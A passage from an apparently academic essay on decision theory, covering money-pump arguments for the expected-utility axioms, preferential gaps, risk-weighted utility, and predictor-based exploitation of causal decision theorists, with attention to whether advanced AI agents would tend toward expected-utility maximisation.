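- Completeness: for any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
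- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a lottery between X and Z to a lottery with the same odds between Y and Z.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends the expected-utility axioms with money pumps. For each axiom, he looks for a series of offers that would lead an agent violating it to knowingly pay for something it could have kept for free. By his own account, he succeeds with the first three axioms and nearly succeeds with continuity.

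Since an exploitable agent can still exist, these pumps bear only on the stability and tendency readings.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose a woman can have one, two or three lumps of sugar in her coffee. She can't taste a one-lump difference, and when she can't taste a difference she prefers less sugar. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she has a sweet tooth. She therefore prefers one lump (A) to two (B), two to three (C), and three to one. Gustafsson uses this example to show how someone could come to have cyclic preferences without being obviously foolish.

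Suppose she starts with A and would pay a little more than $1 to swap any of the three cups for the one she prefers to it. A trader offers her C for A and $1, and she accepts. He then offers B for C and $1, and finally A for B and $1. She accepts both times and now has the cup she started with and $3 less. The trader can repeat this for as long as she has money.

This money pump only works on an agent that treats each offer as if it were the last. Gustafsson also thinks a pump doesn't show that its victim is irrational unless she knows the whole series of offers in advance, because a rational agent can lose to someone who knows more. If she does know the series, she can reason backwards from the final offer. Suppose the trader will make up to four offers in the same order, each for $1, and will leave as soon as she refuses one.

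At the fourth offer she would be holding A again, and she would pay for C. At the third she would be holding B, and accepting would eventually leave her with C, so she would refuse. At the second she would be holding C, and accepting would leave her with B, so she would accept. Accepting the first offer therefore means ending up with B and paying $2. She prefers to keep A, so she refuses the first trade and loses nothing. If there are only three offers, the same reasoning leads her to accept the first and refuse the second. She then pays $1 for C, which she prefers to A.

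Gustafsson designed another series, the Upfront Money Pump, for agents who reason this way. The trader announces three offers and will leave as soon as she accepts one:

1. She pays $1 and keeps A.
2. She swaps A for B at no charge.
3. She swaps A for C at no charge.

She would accept the third offer, because she prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer therefore means getting C, and she prefers B to C, so she would accept the second. Refusing the first then means getting B. She prefers A to B by more than $1, so she pays the dollar. She could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers, but she correctly predicts that she wouldn't refuse them all.

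An agent without foresight does better here. It sees no reason to pay $1 for a cup it already has, doesn't want B, and accepts C. Foresight protects the cyclic agent from the first pump but exposes it to the second. If the cycle persists when every option comes with an extra penny, Gustafsson can lengthen the series until the agent with foresight pays more than $1,000,000 for its own cup of coffee.

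He prefers the Upfront Money Pump to a simpler one in which the trader repeats offers that the agent has refused. The simpler pump works only if she would trust herself to choose rationally even after choosing irrationally, which he finds implausible. In the Upfront Money Pump, the choice that backward reasoning recommends at each step ends the trading, so the argument doesn't depend on what she would do after a mistake.

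The argument still needs several assumptions. The agent must reason backwards, and her preferences must be strong enough that she would pay at least a little to act on them. The series of offers must be possible. She must judge each choice only by what can still happen, an assumption Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. To conclude that her preferences are irrational, he also assumes that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could keep for free, and that preferences which force an agent to be irrational in one possible situation are irrational in every situation.

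Separability is the assumption most open to doubt when predicting what intelligent agents will be like. If the coffee drinker could bind herself at the start to refuse every offer, she would keep A for free, which she prefers to paying $1. An agent that can edit its own code might find this easy. Binding itself would change how it responds to the trader, but it could still prefer three lumps to one. Gustafsson replies that binding oneself is an extra option that wasn't in the original problem, and that it might cost something. If it costs more than $1, the coffee drinker will pay the trader instead.

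An agent that expected many such traders might do better to remove the cycle than to bind itself each time. It would then have to decide which of the three preferences to drop, and the pump gives it no basis for choosing. Yudkowsky writes in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that any of at least six consistent orderings of pizza toppings would stop an agent from paying to go in circles. So even if intelligent agents tend to lose their cycles, they needn't end up with the same preferences.

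Cycles also cause problems when an agent chooses among all the options at once. Under a common rule, an agent may choose an option only if no available option is better, so when A, B and C are all available, no option qualifies. Gustafsson uses a more permissive rule that allows any of the three. Like the alphabetical rule, cycles could impair an agent's thinking if they affected its choice of experiments, but a cycle in its preferences about sugar in coffee wouldn't. A highly intelligent agent can therefore have cyclic preferences, provided they don't affect its research and it can tolerate an occasional loss.

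### Preferences with gaps

Incomplete preferences are easier to defend. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, describes a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. An agent might prefer neither, and still prefer neither if someone adds a dollar to the egg. If the agent were indifferent, the extra dollar would make it prefer the egg. Thornley calls a lack of preference that persists through such small improvements a preferential gap. An agent with a gap can still choose, perhaps arbitrarily, so having to choose doesn't show that its preferences are complete.

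Let A be the egg, A+ the egg plus a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A+ to A but has a gap between B and each of them. It starts with A+. A trader offers it B for A+, then A for B, and the agent has no preference against accepting either offer. If it makes both trades, it ends up with the egg but without the dollar.

Unlike in the coffee case, the agent could refuse either trade without acting against any of its preferences. Gustafsson agrees that this is a poor scheme for an exploiter, who may just end up swapping an album for an egg.

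Thornley proposes a policy that makes a loss impossible. The agent never takes an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. It turned down A+ when it took B, and A is worse than A+, so the policy rules out the second trade and the agent keeps the album.

He also argues that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it reasons backwards. Suppose an agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. It prefers Y to Z, but the policy forbids Y because Y is worse than X, so it has to take Z. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. An agent that looks ahead would have seen that both remaining options were worse than X and taken X in the first place.

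Gustafsson has a stronger pump for agents with gaps. It relies on a principle of precaution: an agent shouldn't take a step that might lead to something worse and can't lead to anything better. Suppose the agent has the egg, and the trader announces four offers, again leaving as soon as it accepts one:

1. It pays $1 and keeps the egg.
2. It pays $2 and keeps the egg.
3. It swaps the egg for the album.
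4. It swaps the egg for the album and pays $1.

The agent might accept or refuse the last offer, because even the album at a cost of $1 is neither better nor worse than the egg. Refusing the third offer therefore risks ending up with the album and a dollar less, with no prospect of anything better than the album, so by the precaution principle the agent accepts it. At the second offer, the agent might then choose either the egg minus $2 or the album. Refusing the first offer therefore risks losing $2 instead of $1, again with no possible gain, so the agent accepts it and pays $1 to keep an egg it already owned.

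An agent that follows Thornley's policy avoids this pump too. Once it has refused to pay $1 for the egg, it will never pay $2 for it, and once it has refused the album when it was free, it will never pay $1 for it. If the agent knows this about itself, it can refuse the first offer without risk and end up with the egg or the album for free.

Gustafsson would object that the policy breaks separability. He thinks a rational agent ignores opportunities it can no longer take, and by the last offer the agent can no longer get the album for free. If the agent had no preference between two options before it adopted a plan, it is hard to see why departing from the plan would be irrational.

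That may be right, but Thornley's argument doesn't require that abandoning the policy be irrational. He distinguishes the philosopher's claim that rational agents must satisfy an axiom from the claim, common in AI safety, that advanced agents will satisfy it. An agent that follows his policy never acts against its preferences and never loses money to these pumps, so it has no reason to abandon the policy, even if rationality doesn't require the policy. The agent has to change only its behaviour and can keep the gap in its preferences.

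### Coherence theorems and their critics

Thornley's larger target is the belief that mathematicians have already settled the matter. Writers on AI often appeal to "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent will give things up for nothing unless its behaviour fits expected-utility maximisation. He traces this claim to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro and argues that no such theorem exists. The usual candidates prove other things:

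| Theorem or argument | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit expected utility. They don't mention losses. |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break certain rules will accept bets that guarantee a loss. They don't constrain preferences. |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities. |
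| Complete class theorem | An agent avoids dominated policies only if it maximises expected utility, assuming its preferences are already complete and transitive. |

A policy is dominated if another does at least as well in every circumstance and better in some. The last theorem comes closest to the popular claim, but it assumes that preferences are complete, so it doesn't apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences.

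One reader replied with a short theorem about losses. It assumes that, for every pair of worlds, there is an amount an agent would pay to move from one to the other. If no round trip makes the agent pay a positive total, then it can't be willing to pay to move from the first world to the second, pay again to move to a third, and then return to the first for free. The reader noted that the theorem assumes completeness, since it gives the agent a price for every pair of worlds. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it only rules out cycles. In the end they agreed about the mathematics but not about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

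Other commenters disputed the title of *There are no coherence theorems*. One preferred Yudkowsky's loose definition, which counts any result showing that an agent that avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour is consistent in some way. Many coherence theorems exist under that definition. Another thought Thornley needed a more compelling case against completeness and against other possible ways of building a guaranteed loss. The second objection matters more here because his policy protects only against money pumps.

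Thornley also says that Gustafsson's money pumps for the remaining axioms depend on completeness, so anyone who rejects completeness can resist them too. This is true of the versions of those axioms that expected-utility theory needs, but Gustafsson's pumps against strict cycles and against the most direct violations of independence don't assume completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences can therefore still lose money if its preferences also contain a strict cycle.

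In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell give a different argument against gaps, one that doesn't involve an exploiter. They imagine choosing a pizza together, with each able to veto any swap. Wentworth likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. Lorell likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a gap between anchovy and each of the others. Wentworth would veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell would veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom, even though making both swaps would have given them pepperoni, which they both prefer.

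Their solution is a contract that uses chance. Wentworth gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy with some probability, and Lorell has some probability of giving up his veto on moving from anchovy to pepperoni. They set the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before, but some of their mushroom pizzas become pepperoni pizzas, so both gain. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps like these in its preferences has a reason to commit itself to more complete ones, and that only preferences equivalent to a utility function are stable.

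They offer this as a core idea that still needs rigorous treatment, and they list some problems with it. The pair ignore future offers while trading but think ahead when they write the contract. They also need to agree about which offers are likely. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen says the claim that gaps lead agents into dominated strategies is false and presents theorems in reply. A commenter on the paper objected that the proposal only brings forward the "trammelling", the process by which an agent's gaps stop making a difference to what it does. On this view, the agent narrows its choices at the start instead of gradually.

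The pizza argument assumes that the pair accept a swap only if they prefer it, but a gap in their preferences leaves them free to accept or refuse. They could use the same probabilities to decide when to accept swaps they have no preference about, and they would get the same extra pepperoni without changing what they like. Someone who identifies preferences with behaviour will say that the pair have now completed their preferences, while someone who looks at how they decide will say that the gap is still there and that they have planned around it. The gap might affect their choices again if they faced an offer that their plan didn't cover.

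Adam Bales's *Will AI avoid exploitation?* addresses the more general prediction that advanced AI will maximise expected utility. According to Harris's summary of the paper, the prediction would be useful if three claims held: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and we can predict what an expected-utility maximiser will do. Bales argues that all three are false.

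The axiom of continuity gives a reason to doubt the second claim. An agent violates continuity if it prefers two candy bars to one, and either to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death for the second bar. Gustafsson shows that such an agent will pay a fixed amount to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of the outcome it dreads. But the agent gets something it wants for its money, so this isn't a sure loss. He calls his argument "almost a money-pump argument" and thinks it is still compelling as an account of rationality. An agent could nevertheless avoid every sure loss without maximising expected utility.

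The strict claim fails, but a weaker one could still hold. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Rohin Shah and others that coherence arguments do give reason to expect advanced AI to tend to be goal-directed. A claim about a force fits the tendency reading better than a theorem would, because a force can be real without acting on every agent. The pizza argument may describe such a force, since it gives some agents with gaps in their preferences a reason to behave more like expected-utility maximisers. How much their behaviour would change depends on how often they meet offers that leave them worse off because of those gaps.

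### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

An agent can have complete and transitive preferences and still break independence. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which she defends in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), is a rule of this kind. List a gamble's outcomes from worst to best as $x_1,\dots,x_n$, with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$. The value of the gamble is

$$\mathrm{REU}=u(x_1)+\sum_{i=2}^{n} r(p_i+\dots+p_n)\,\big[u(x_i)-u(x_{i-1})\big]$$

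The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, which it is guaranteed at minimum. It then adds each possible improvement in utility, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. If *r(p)* = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r(p)* = *p*², a 50% chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of the improvement's utility, so the agent is cautious about risk even when its utilities already reflect how much it values different amounts of money.

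Buchak's rule allows a well-known pattern of choices that Maurice Allais described. There are four lotteries:

| Lottery | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance | Expected utility | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1M | $1M | $1M | 1.00 | 1.0000 |
| L2 | $0 | $5M | $1M | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| L3 | $1M | $1M | $0 | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| L4 | $0 | $5M | $0 | 0.20 | 0.0200 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2, because they don't want to risk losing a guaranteed $1 million, but prefer L4 to L3, where they will probably get nothing either way. The last two columns use utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million, with *r(p)* = *p*². An agent that follows Buchak's rule with these numbers makes both popular choices.

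An expected-utility maximiser could not do the same, whatever its utilities. L1 and L2 give the same prize in the 89% column, and so do L3 and L4. Without that column, the two pairs are identical, so any utilities that favour L1 over L2 also favour L3 over L4.

Gustafsson's pump against violations of independence works on this agent as follows. The agent owns a ticket that pays $1 million whatever happens. Someone will draw a ball from an urn with 89 white balls and 11 black ones. A trader says that if the ball is black, he will offer to swap the million for a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. If the agent sees a black ball, it will accept, because the gamble is then worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and the sure million is worth 1.

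Before the draw, the agent can see that it would accept the gamble. Unless it can get rid of the trader, it effectively holds L2, which it values at 0.9901, instead of L1. It will therefore pay him to go away. If its utility is proportional to money up to $1 million, it will pay as much as $9,900, although it could have kept the whole million for free by refusing the gamble. An expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities would also take the gamble after a black ball, but it has no reason to pay because it prefers L2 to L1 from the start.

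Some agents who make the Allais choices would refuse the gamble after a black ball, so this pump wouldn't work on them. Gustafsson has a second pump that works on anyone with the Allais preferences. A fair coin decides whether the agent will hold L2 or L3. The trader says that after the toss he will let the agent pay $2 to exchange L2 for L1 or L3 for L4. The agent would accept either offer. But before the toss, it has a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, whether it would accept both offers or neither. It foresees paying $2 for no benefit, so it pays $1 now to cancel the offers.

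The agent in these examples uses sophisticated choice, which means it predicts its own later choices and picks the best first step given those predictions. The coffee drinker used the same backward reasoning, and it doesn't protect the agent from either pump.

Resolute choice does protect the agent. A resolute agent picks the best overall plan at the start and carries it out, even if it would otherwise prefer to do something else later. In the urn example, it plans to refuse the gamble and keeps its million. In the coin example, the agent with the numbers above would plan to exchange L2 for L1 but keep L3. That plan changes its overall chances, so it gets something it values for the $2 it pays.

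Gustafsson distinguishes six ways in which an agent could be resolute and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments. If the agent acts against its preference after the black ball, he says it is choosing irrationally. If adopting the plan changes its preferences, it escapes by giving up the preferences that the pump was meant to discredit. If adopting the plan is supposed to make it unable to accept the gamble, he thinks this misdescribes planning, since someone who has made a plan can still depart from it. He also repeats that binding oneself is a new option, which may require giving something up.

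In two further approaches, the agent cares about sticking to its plans, either as part of what it wants or as a preference about its preferences. Gustafsson thinks it would be irrational to care about this for its own sake, since the reasons for making the plan may no longer apply. In the last approach, the agent follows a plan only when it doesn't prefer to depart from it, as in Thornley's policy for gaps. That doesn't help with the urn, because the agent clearly prefers the gamble after a black ball is drawn.

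These objections challenge resolute choice as an account of rationality, but they are weaker as predictions about machines. A program can commit itself to a plan by deleting the code that would reconsider it. Acting on a plan made before the draw is also close to what updateless decision theory recommends, and its defenders would deny that the later preference has any special authority.

A sophisticated agent would choose to become resolute if it could do so easily. A resolute agent can follow every plan a sophisticated one would, and others too, so at the start its prospects look at least as good. In the urn example they look better, because the agent keeps its million without paying the trader. After the change, the agent would still give extra weight to bad outcomes, so it would still value L1 above L2 and L4 above L3 when it made its plan. It would only stop making fresh decisions at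 each step. An intelligent agent therefore has a reason to give up the combination of risk weighting and sophisticated choice, but it can do so by becoming resolute, without becoming an expected-utility maximiser.

### Agents that never meet a trader

Gustafsson holds that being rational can't depend on luck, so preferences that would get an agent exploited in some possible situation are irrational even if the situation never arises. He doesn't claim that money pumps are common, or that having preferences which satisfy the axioms is useful. An agent that has cyclic preferences but lives alone may be irrational in this sense and never lose money. But whether intelligent agents would tend to lose these preferences depends heavily on how often situations arise in which they would be exploited.

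An agent can lose resources even without a trader to exploit it. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky describes someone with circular preferences about which city to be in, who wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. The driver isn't trying to exploit the passenger, who would also waste time by walking. Like the first loss in the coffee case, this one depends on the agent failing to look ahead, so intelligence should prevent it even if the preferences remain circular.

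The Upfront Money Pump is less likely to arise naturally. The agent must be able to pay early to avoid its own later choices, and a trader would usually have to arrange the options in that order on purpose. Losses from risk weighting seem more likely to arise by accident. The agent with the million-dollar ticket would pay just as readily to avoid a gamble that no trader had arranged. For example, it might pay a fee to close an investment account because it expects that certain news would lead it to make risky investments it would rather not make. If no such situations arise, or if the agent can stick to a plan, it loses nothing.

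Missed gains are a weaker test of rationality than sure losses, because even an expected-utility maximiser can't always avoid them. Gustafsson imagines a trader who makes an endless series of offers, each of which gives the agent more money. If the agent accepts every offer, it has to give all the money back and pay extra. An agent that simply likes money seems to have a reason to accept each offer, which would lead to a loss. Gustafsson answers that an agent that looks ahead can't be rationally required to accept them all, because it would foresee the loss and refuse the first. But whenever it stops accepting, it could have had more money by stopping later.

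The pizza case also involves a missed gain, so by Gustafsson's standard it doesn't show that gaps are irrational. But an agent that notices the gain still has a reason to change its behaviour. The offers in that case come at random, and no one is trying to exploit the pair. An agent with gaps and no competitors could go on eating mushroom pizza indefinitely. In the competitive world that Miller and colleagues describe, it would have to plan around its gaps or fill them in.

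## A causal decision theorist facing a seller who predicts it

A CDT agent can satisfy all the expected-utility axioms, which protects it from money pumps, and still lose money to a trader who can predict what it will buy. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a deal that a CDT agent accepts even though it loses money on average and could have walked away. Newcomb's problem doesn't show such a loss, because a CDT agent gains $1,000 from the game and, since it expects box B to be empty, wouldn't pay more than $1,000 to play.

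### The seller's offer

A seller has two boxes for sale at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected it not to buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

| Seller's prediction | Box 1 holds | Box 2 holds |
|---|---|---|
| buyer takes Box 1 | $0 | $3 |
| buyer takes Box 2 | $3 | $0 |
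| buyer takes neither | $3 | $3 |

If the buyer takes Box 1, there is a 25% chance that the seller predicted something else, so the box contains $0.75 on average and costs $1. The same is true of Box 2, so buying either box loses $0.25 on average. An EDT agent therefore buys neither.

A CDT agent reasons that its purchase can't change what the seller did yesterday. It therefore uses the probability it gave to each box being full before it took its own choice into account. Let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_0$ be its probabilities that the seller predicted Box 1, Box 2 and neither. The expected contents of the boxes are then

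$$E_1=3(p_0+p_2),\qquad E_2=3(p_0+p_1),\qquad E_1+E_2=3(1+p_0)\ge 3$$

The expected values of the two boxes add up to at least $3, so at least one must be $1.50 or more. Whatever the agent believes about the prediction, at least one box therefore seems to offer an expected profit of $0.50 or more, so the agent buys a box.

Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that this is worse than a problem rigged against CDT, where the agent only gets less than others do. Here the agent pays money it could have kept, so other people have an incentive to make it the offer.

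### Why better forecasting doesn't help

The buyer knows how accurate the seller is. As soon as it has paid, it believes that its box is probably empty and wishes it had bought the other one. After a thousand purchases it would have lost about $250, and the seller's record would match the 75% accuracy that the buyer expected from the start.

Knowing itself better doesn't help the buyer either. Suppose the buyer studies its own habits and becomes 90% sure that it will take Box 1, and that the seller, when wrong, always names the other box. The chance that Box 1 is full is then 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 30%, and the chance for Box 2 is 70%. Box 2 now seems to offer a profit of $1.10, so the buyer turns to it. But once the buyer expects to take Box 2, Box 1 looks better. A better forecast can change which box the buyer prefers, but it never makes leaving both look best.

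Intelligence would help if it made the buyer impossible to predict, but the seller doesn't need to be very accurate. If she is right 51% of the time, she can put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. A CDT agent will value at least one box at $1.01 or more, but the box it buys will contain only about $0.99 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds against people. A clever person might learn to beat such a program. But however intelligent a deterministic computer program is, a seller who has its source code can predict it by running a copy.

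### Paying to avoid the offer

In the second version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer will face the offer on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. She hasn't tried to predict whether the buyer will accept this, and the buyer cannot commit on Monday to what it will do on Tuesday.

A CDT agent pays the $0.20 on Monday because it forecasts its Tuesday choice like any other future event, and it expects to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average. So it loses $0.20 for certain, when it could have kept all its money by refusing both offers.

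The agent pays on Monday because it foresees that it will make the bad purchase on Tuesday. An agent that didn't think about Tuesday would refuse to pay on Monday and then make the purchase. The problem doesn't come from the rule the agent uses on Monday, since an agent that followed EDT on Monday and knew it would follow CDT on Tuesday would pay too. An obvious repair is to follow on Tuesday whatever plan CDT would have favoured on Monday. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that this stops the agent from paying the $0.20, since buying nothing costs less than opting out. It doesn't help with the original offer, where there is no earlier decision at which to make a plan.

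Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, describes a similar case without a seller. The agent can take an envelope holding $40 or one of two boxes that hold $100 between them. If a reliable predictor expected the agent to take a box, she put all $100 in the other one. If she expected it to take the envelope, she put $50 in each box. Because the boxes' expected values add up to $100, CDT always values at least one of them at $50 or more, so the agent leaves the envelope and probably gets nothing. If it can choose beforehand between facing this problem and simply receiving $35, it takes the $35. Spencer doesn't think this preference is irrational for someone who knows she will choose by CDT. He thinks the mistake is being such a person, because a rational agent would never need protection from her own later choices.

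### Coins, simulations and independent choices

A causal decision theorist might toss a coin to choose a box. If the seller can't predict how it lands, the buyer gets a full box half the time and makes $0.50 on average. But CDT never strictly prefers the coin, because a random pick is worth the average of the two boxes, and the box the agent expects to hold more is worth at least that much. An agent that breaks ties by taking the first box will never use a coin, and an extra cent in one box may be enough to break the tie. A CDT agent would therefore pay nothing for a coin, even though using it would turn the agent's average loss into a profit. An EDT agent would strictly prefer to toss the coin and would pay up to $0.50 for one.

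Ahmed made a similar point in a scenario where Death predicts where the agent will go and a randomising device is available at a price. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* defends CDT by questioning both the device and Death's uncanny predictive power. The seller needs much less predictive power than Death, but she may want to discourage the agent from choosing by coin toss. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that she could watch for a toss and empty both boxes if she sees one. Tossing then causes a loss, so the CDT agent avoids it and faces the original problem again. Watching for a toss requires some ability to observe the agent, but not obviously more than predicting its choice does.

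In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) defends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and thinks present-day methods could predict people well enough to make EDT and CDT disagree there. But he argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating a person's thoughts. Someone facing such a predictor couldn't be sure she wasn't the simulation, and CDT would then tell her to take one box, because her choice might cause the million to be there.

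A buyer that thinks it might be the seller's simulation has a causal reason to refuse, since a simulated refusal leads the seller to fill both boxes for the real buyer. But if it expects both itself and its counterpart to refuse, it has a reason to buy, because it will gain $2 if it is the real buyer and change nothing if it is the simulation. Appealing to simulation therefore leaves CDT without a settled answer. The appeal also doesn't apply to a seller who relies on rough statistical patterns.

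One could instead deny that the buyer should treat its purchase as evidence about the prediction. Some philosophers hold that people should regard their own acts as independent of the past while deliberating. In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz discusses an argument for this requirement in which a gambling addict's past lapses suggest that she will gamble again but give her no reason to. He agrees with Ahmed that the requirement is unmotivated, because a fact about the past can make an act likely without being a reason for it.

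The proposal also gives up some of the intelligence that the agent was supposed to combine with CDT. A buyer that follows it becomes a worse forecaster, since anyone with the seller's records could predict the contents of its box better than it can. The buyer still thinks at least one box is worth $1.50, so it still buys and still loses money.

### Deliberating to an equilibrium

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer base their calculation on the beliefs the buyer has before it deliberates. His version of CDT requires an act to have the highest expected utility at the time of choice, when the agent has updated its beliefs about the prediction to reflect what it intends to do. Philosophers call such an act ratifiable.

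None of the buyer's options is ratifiable. If it settles on Box 1, it thinks the money is probably in Box 2, and if it settles on refusing, it thinks both boxes are probably full and that it is giving up a profit of $2. Schwarz concludes that the buyer should remain undecided and let its indecision resolve itself. If the seller can't predict the outcome, this works like a coin toss. The buyer then expects to make $0.50, so it has no reason to pay $0.20 on Monday, and it does better than an EDT agent that refuses both offers.

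If the seller can predict the buyer, the buyer has no stable state. While undecided, it expects to lose $0.25, yet choosing either box outright seems to offer a profit of $0.50. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz says he isn't sure what an agent should do in such cases. Perhaps every option is forbidden, rationality doesn't settle the matter, or there is some backup rule. He finds it intuitive that refusing is better than buying. A backup rule that ranked the options this way would remove the problem, but the agent would then be protected by that rule rather than by CDT's usual calculation.

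Dmitri Gallow replied to Schwarz that an equilibrium always exists if we treat it as a state of belief about what one will do, rather than as a further option. But Schwarz wants decision theory to give instructions for building an ideal agent, and a machine that is 50% confident of each purchase still needs a way to choose between them. If it chooses with an ordinary random-number program, a seller who knows the code and the starting value can work out which box it will buy.

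Schwarz also says that nobody defends the version of CDT that evaluates acts by the beliefs held before deliberation, and suggests calling it "strawman CDT". Gallow answered that Brad Armendt defends a related view, on which an act is permissible at any moment when it has the highest expected utility. Someone with this view can buy a box as soon as it looks best, without waiting for a stable state.

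Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a different modification that works even against a seller who foresees everything. The buyer could consider several probability distributions, including one where Box 1 is probably empty and another where Box 2 is, and judge each act by the distribution that is worst for it. Buying either box then looks like a loss, so the buyer refuses both. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so brings an extra $1,000 under every distribution.

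### Ahmed's two-stage bets

Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) argues against CDT with cases in which the agent chooses twice. In one, Psycho Insurance, pressing a button costs the agent $1 if a predictor expected the press and pays $1 if the predictor didn't. Before learning the result, the agent may bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 if so and losing $1.50 if not. The agent trusts the predictor, so it will take the bet.

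An agent that presses and then bets always loses $0.50. If the prediction is correct, the agent loses $1 on the button and wins $0.50 on the bet. If it is wrong, the agent wins $1 on the button and loses $1.50 on the bet. If *p* is the agent's probability that the predictor expected it to press, not pressing has an expected value of 0.50 − 2*p* dollars. An agent that follows CDT therefore presses, and accepts the sure loss, whenever *p* is above one half.

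Schwarz answers that *p* shouldn't stay fixed while the agent deliberates. As the agent comes to think it won't press, it also comes to think the predictor expected this. This gives three stable states: deciding to press (worth −$0.50), deciding not to press (worth $0.50) and being evenly undecided (worth $0). Schwarz prefers a "best-equilibrium" version of CDT, which chooses not to press and so loses no money. A version that allows any stable state might still let the agent press, though he doubts that pressing is really stable.

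Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance depends on a principle about sequences of choices rather than on a sure loss. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing, and the other box is empty. After choosing, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right.

| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
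| Two boxes, bet she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

A CDT agent will bet that she was right. But the plan in the fourth row beats the one in the first whatever she predicted, and the plan in the second beats the one in the third. Causal decision theorists defend two-boxing by saying that one shouldn't choose an act when another is certain to be better. Ahmed argues that the same reasoning should forbid choosing a sequence of acts when another sequence is certain to be better.

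Schwarz replies in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* that an agent controls only its present choice, so it should treat its later choices like those of another person. Two people in a prisoner's dilemma may both know that a different pair of choices would have been better, but neither can bring that pair about. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about sequences. Best-equilibrium CDT also does well here, since it takes one box, bets on the predictor and probably leaves with $125.

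In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed (2018) traces these problems to the idea that agents have a special perspective on the acts they are considering. From that perspective, evidence that any observer could use is irrelevant or invisible. After acting, the agent uses that evidence for its next decision, so the two decisions can work against each other.

Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* describes a decision that poses a harder problem for the equilibrium versions. As Schwarz presents it, the agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, with A following C. A predictor has foreseen both choices. She put $0 in the box she expected the agent to end up with, $100 in the one after it, and a debt of $100 in the remaining one.

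Suppose the agent has taken A. If it intends to keep A, it believes that B holds $100, so swapping would gain it $40. If it intends to swap, it believes that A holds a debt of $100 and B holds nothing, so swapping is again $40 better. Swapping is therefore the only stable choice, and it leaves the agent with an empty box and $60 less. An EDT agent keeps A and breaks even. Choosing the option with the best worst case would also lead the agent to swap. It can practically rule out a prediction that it would end up with C, so the worst case is −$60 if it swaps and −$100 if it doesn't.

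Schwarz accepts that CDT recommends the swap and says the predictor has given CDT agents worse boxes, as in Newcomb's problem. Before the game starts, a CDT agent could foresee its loss and would decline to play. If it was already committed to playing, it would pay almost $60 to get out.

### Whether the losses count against CDT

Several philosophers think an agent can lose money over a series of choices without being irrational, including Spencer, although he rejects CDT. In his variant of Newcomb Insurance, the agent loses $15 for certain when another sequence would have gained $25 for certain. He treats the agent's earlier and later selves as two players in a prisoner's dilemma, because each, by its own estimate, does better with the choice it makes whatever the other does. He finds both choices rational. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that, given the assumptions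 behind these charges of inconsistency, any decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates faces a similar charge.

Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that inconsistency over time isn't always a sign of irrationality. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent stops favoring one-boxing after the predictor examines it, because it can no longer influence what the boxes contain. In the seller's case, the buyer loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday. The original offer also involves only one choice, so inconsistency over time can't explain the loss there. A causal decision theorist can still reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that the buyer chose rationally, even though the buyer ends up poorer.

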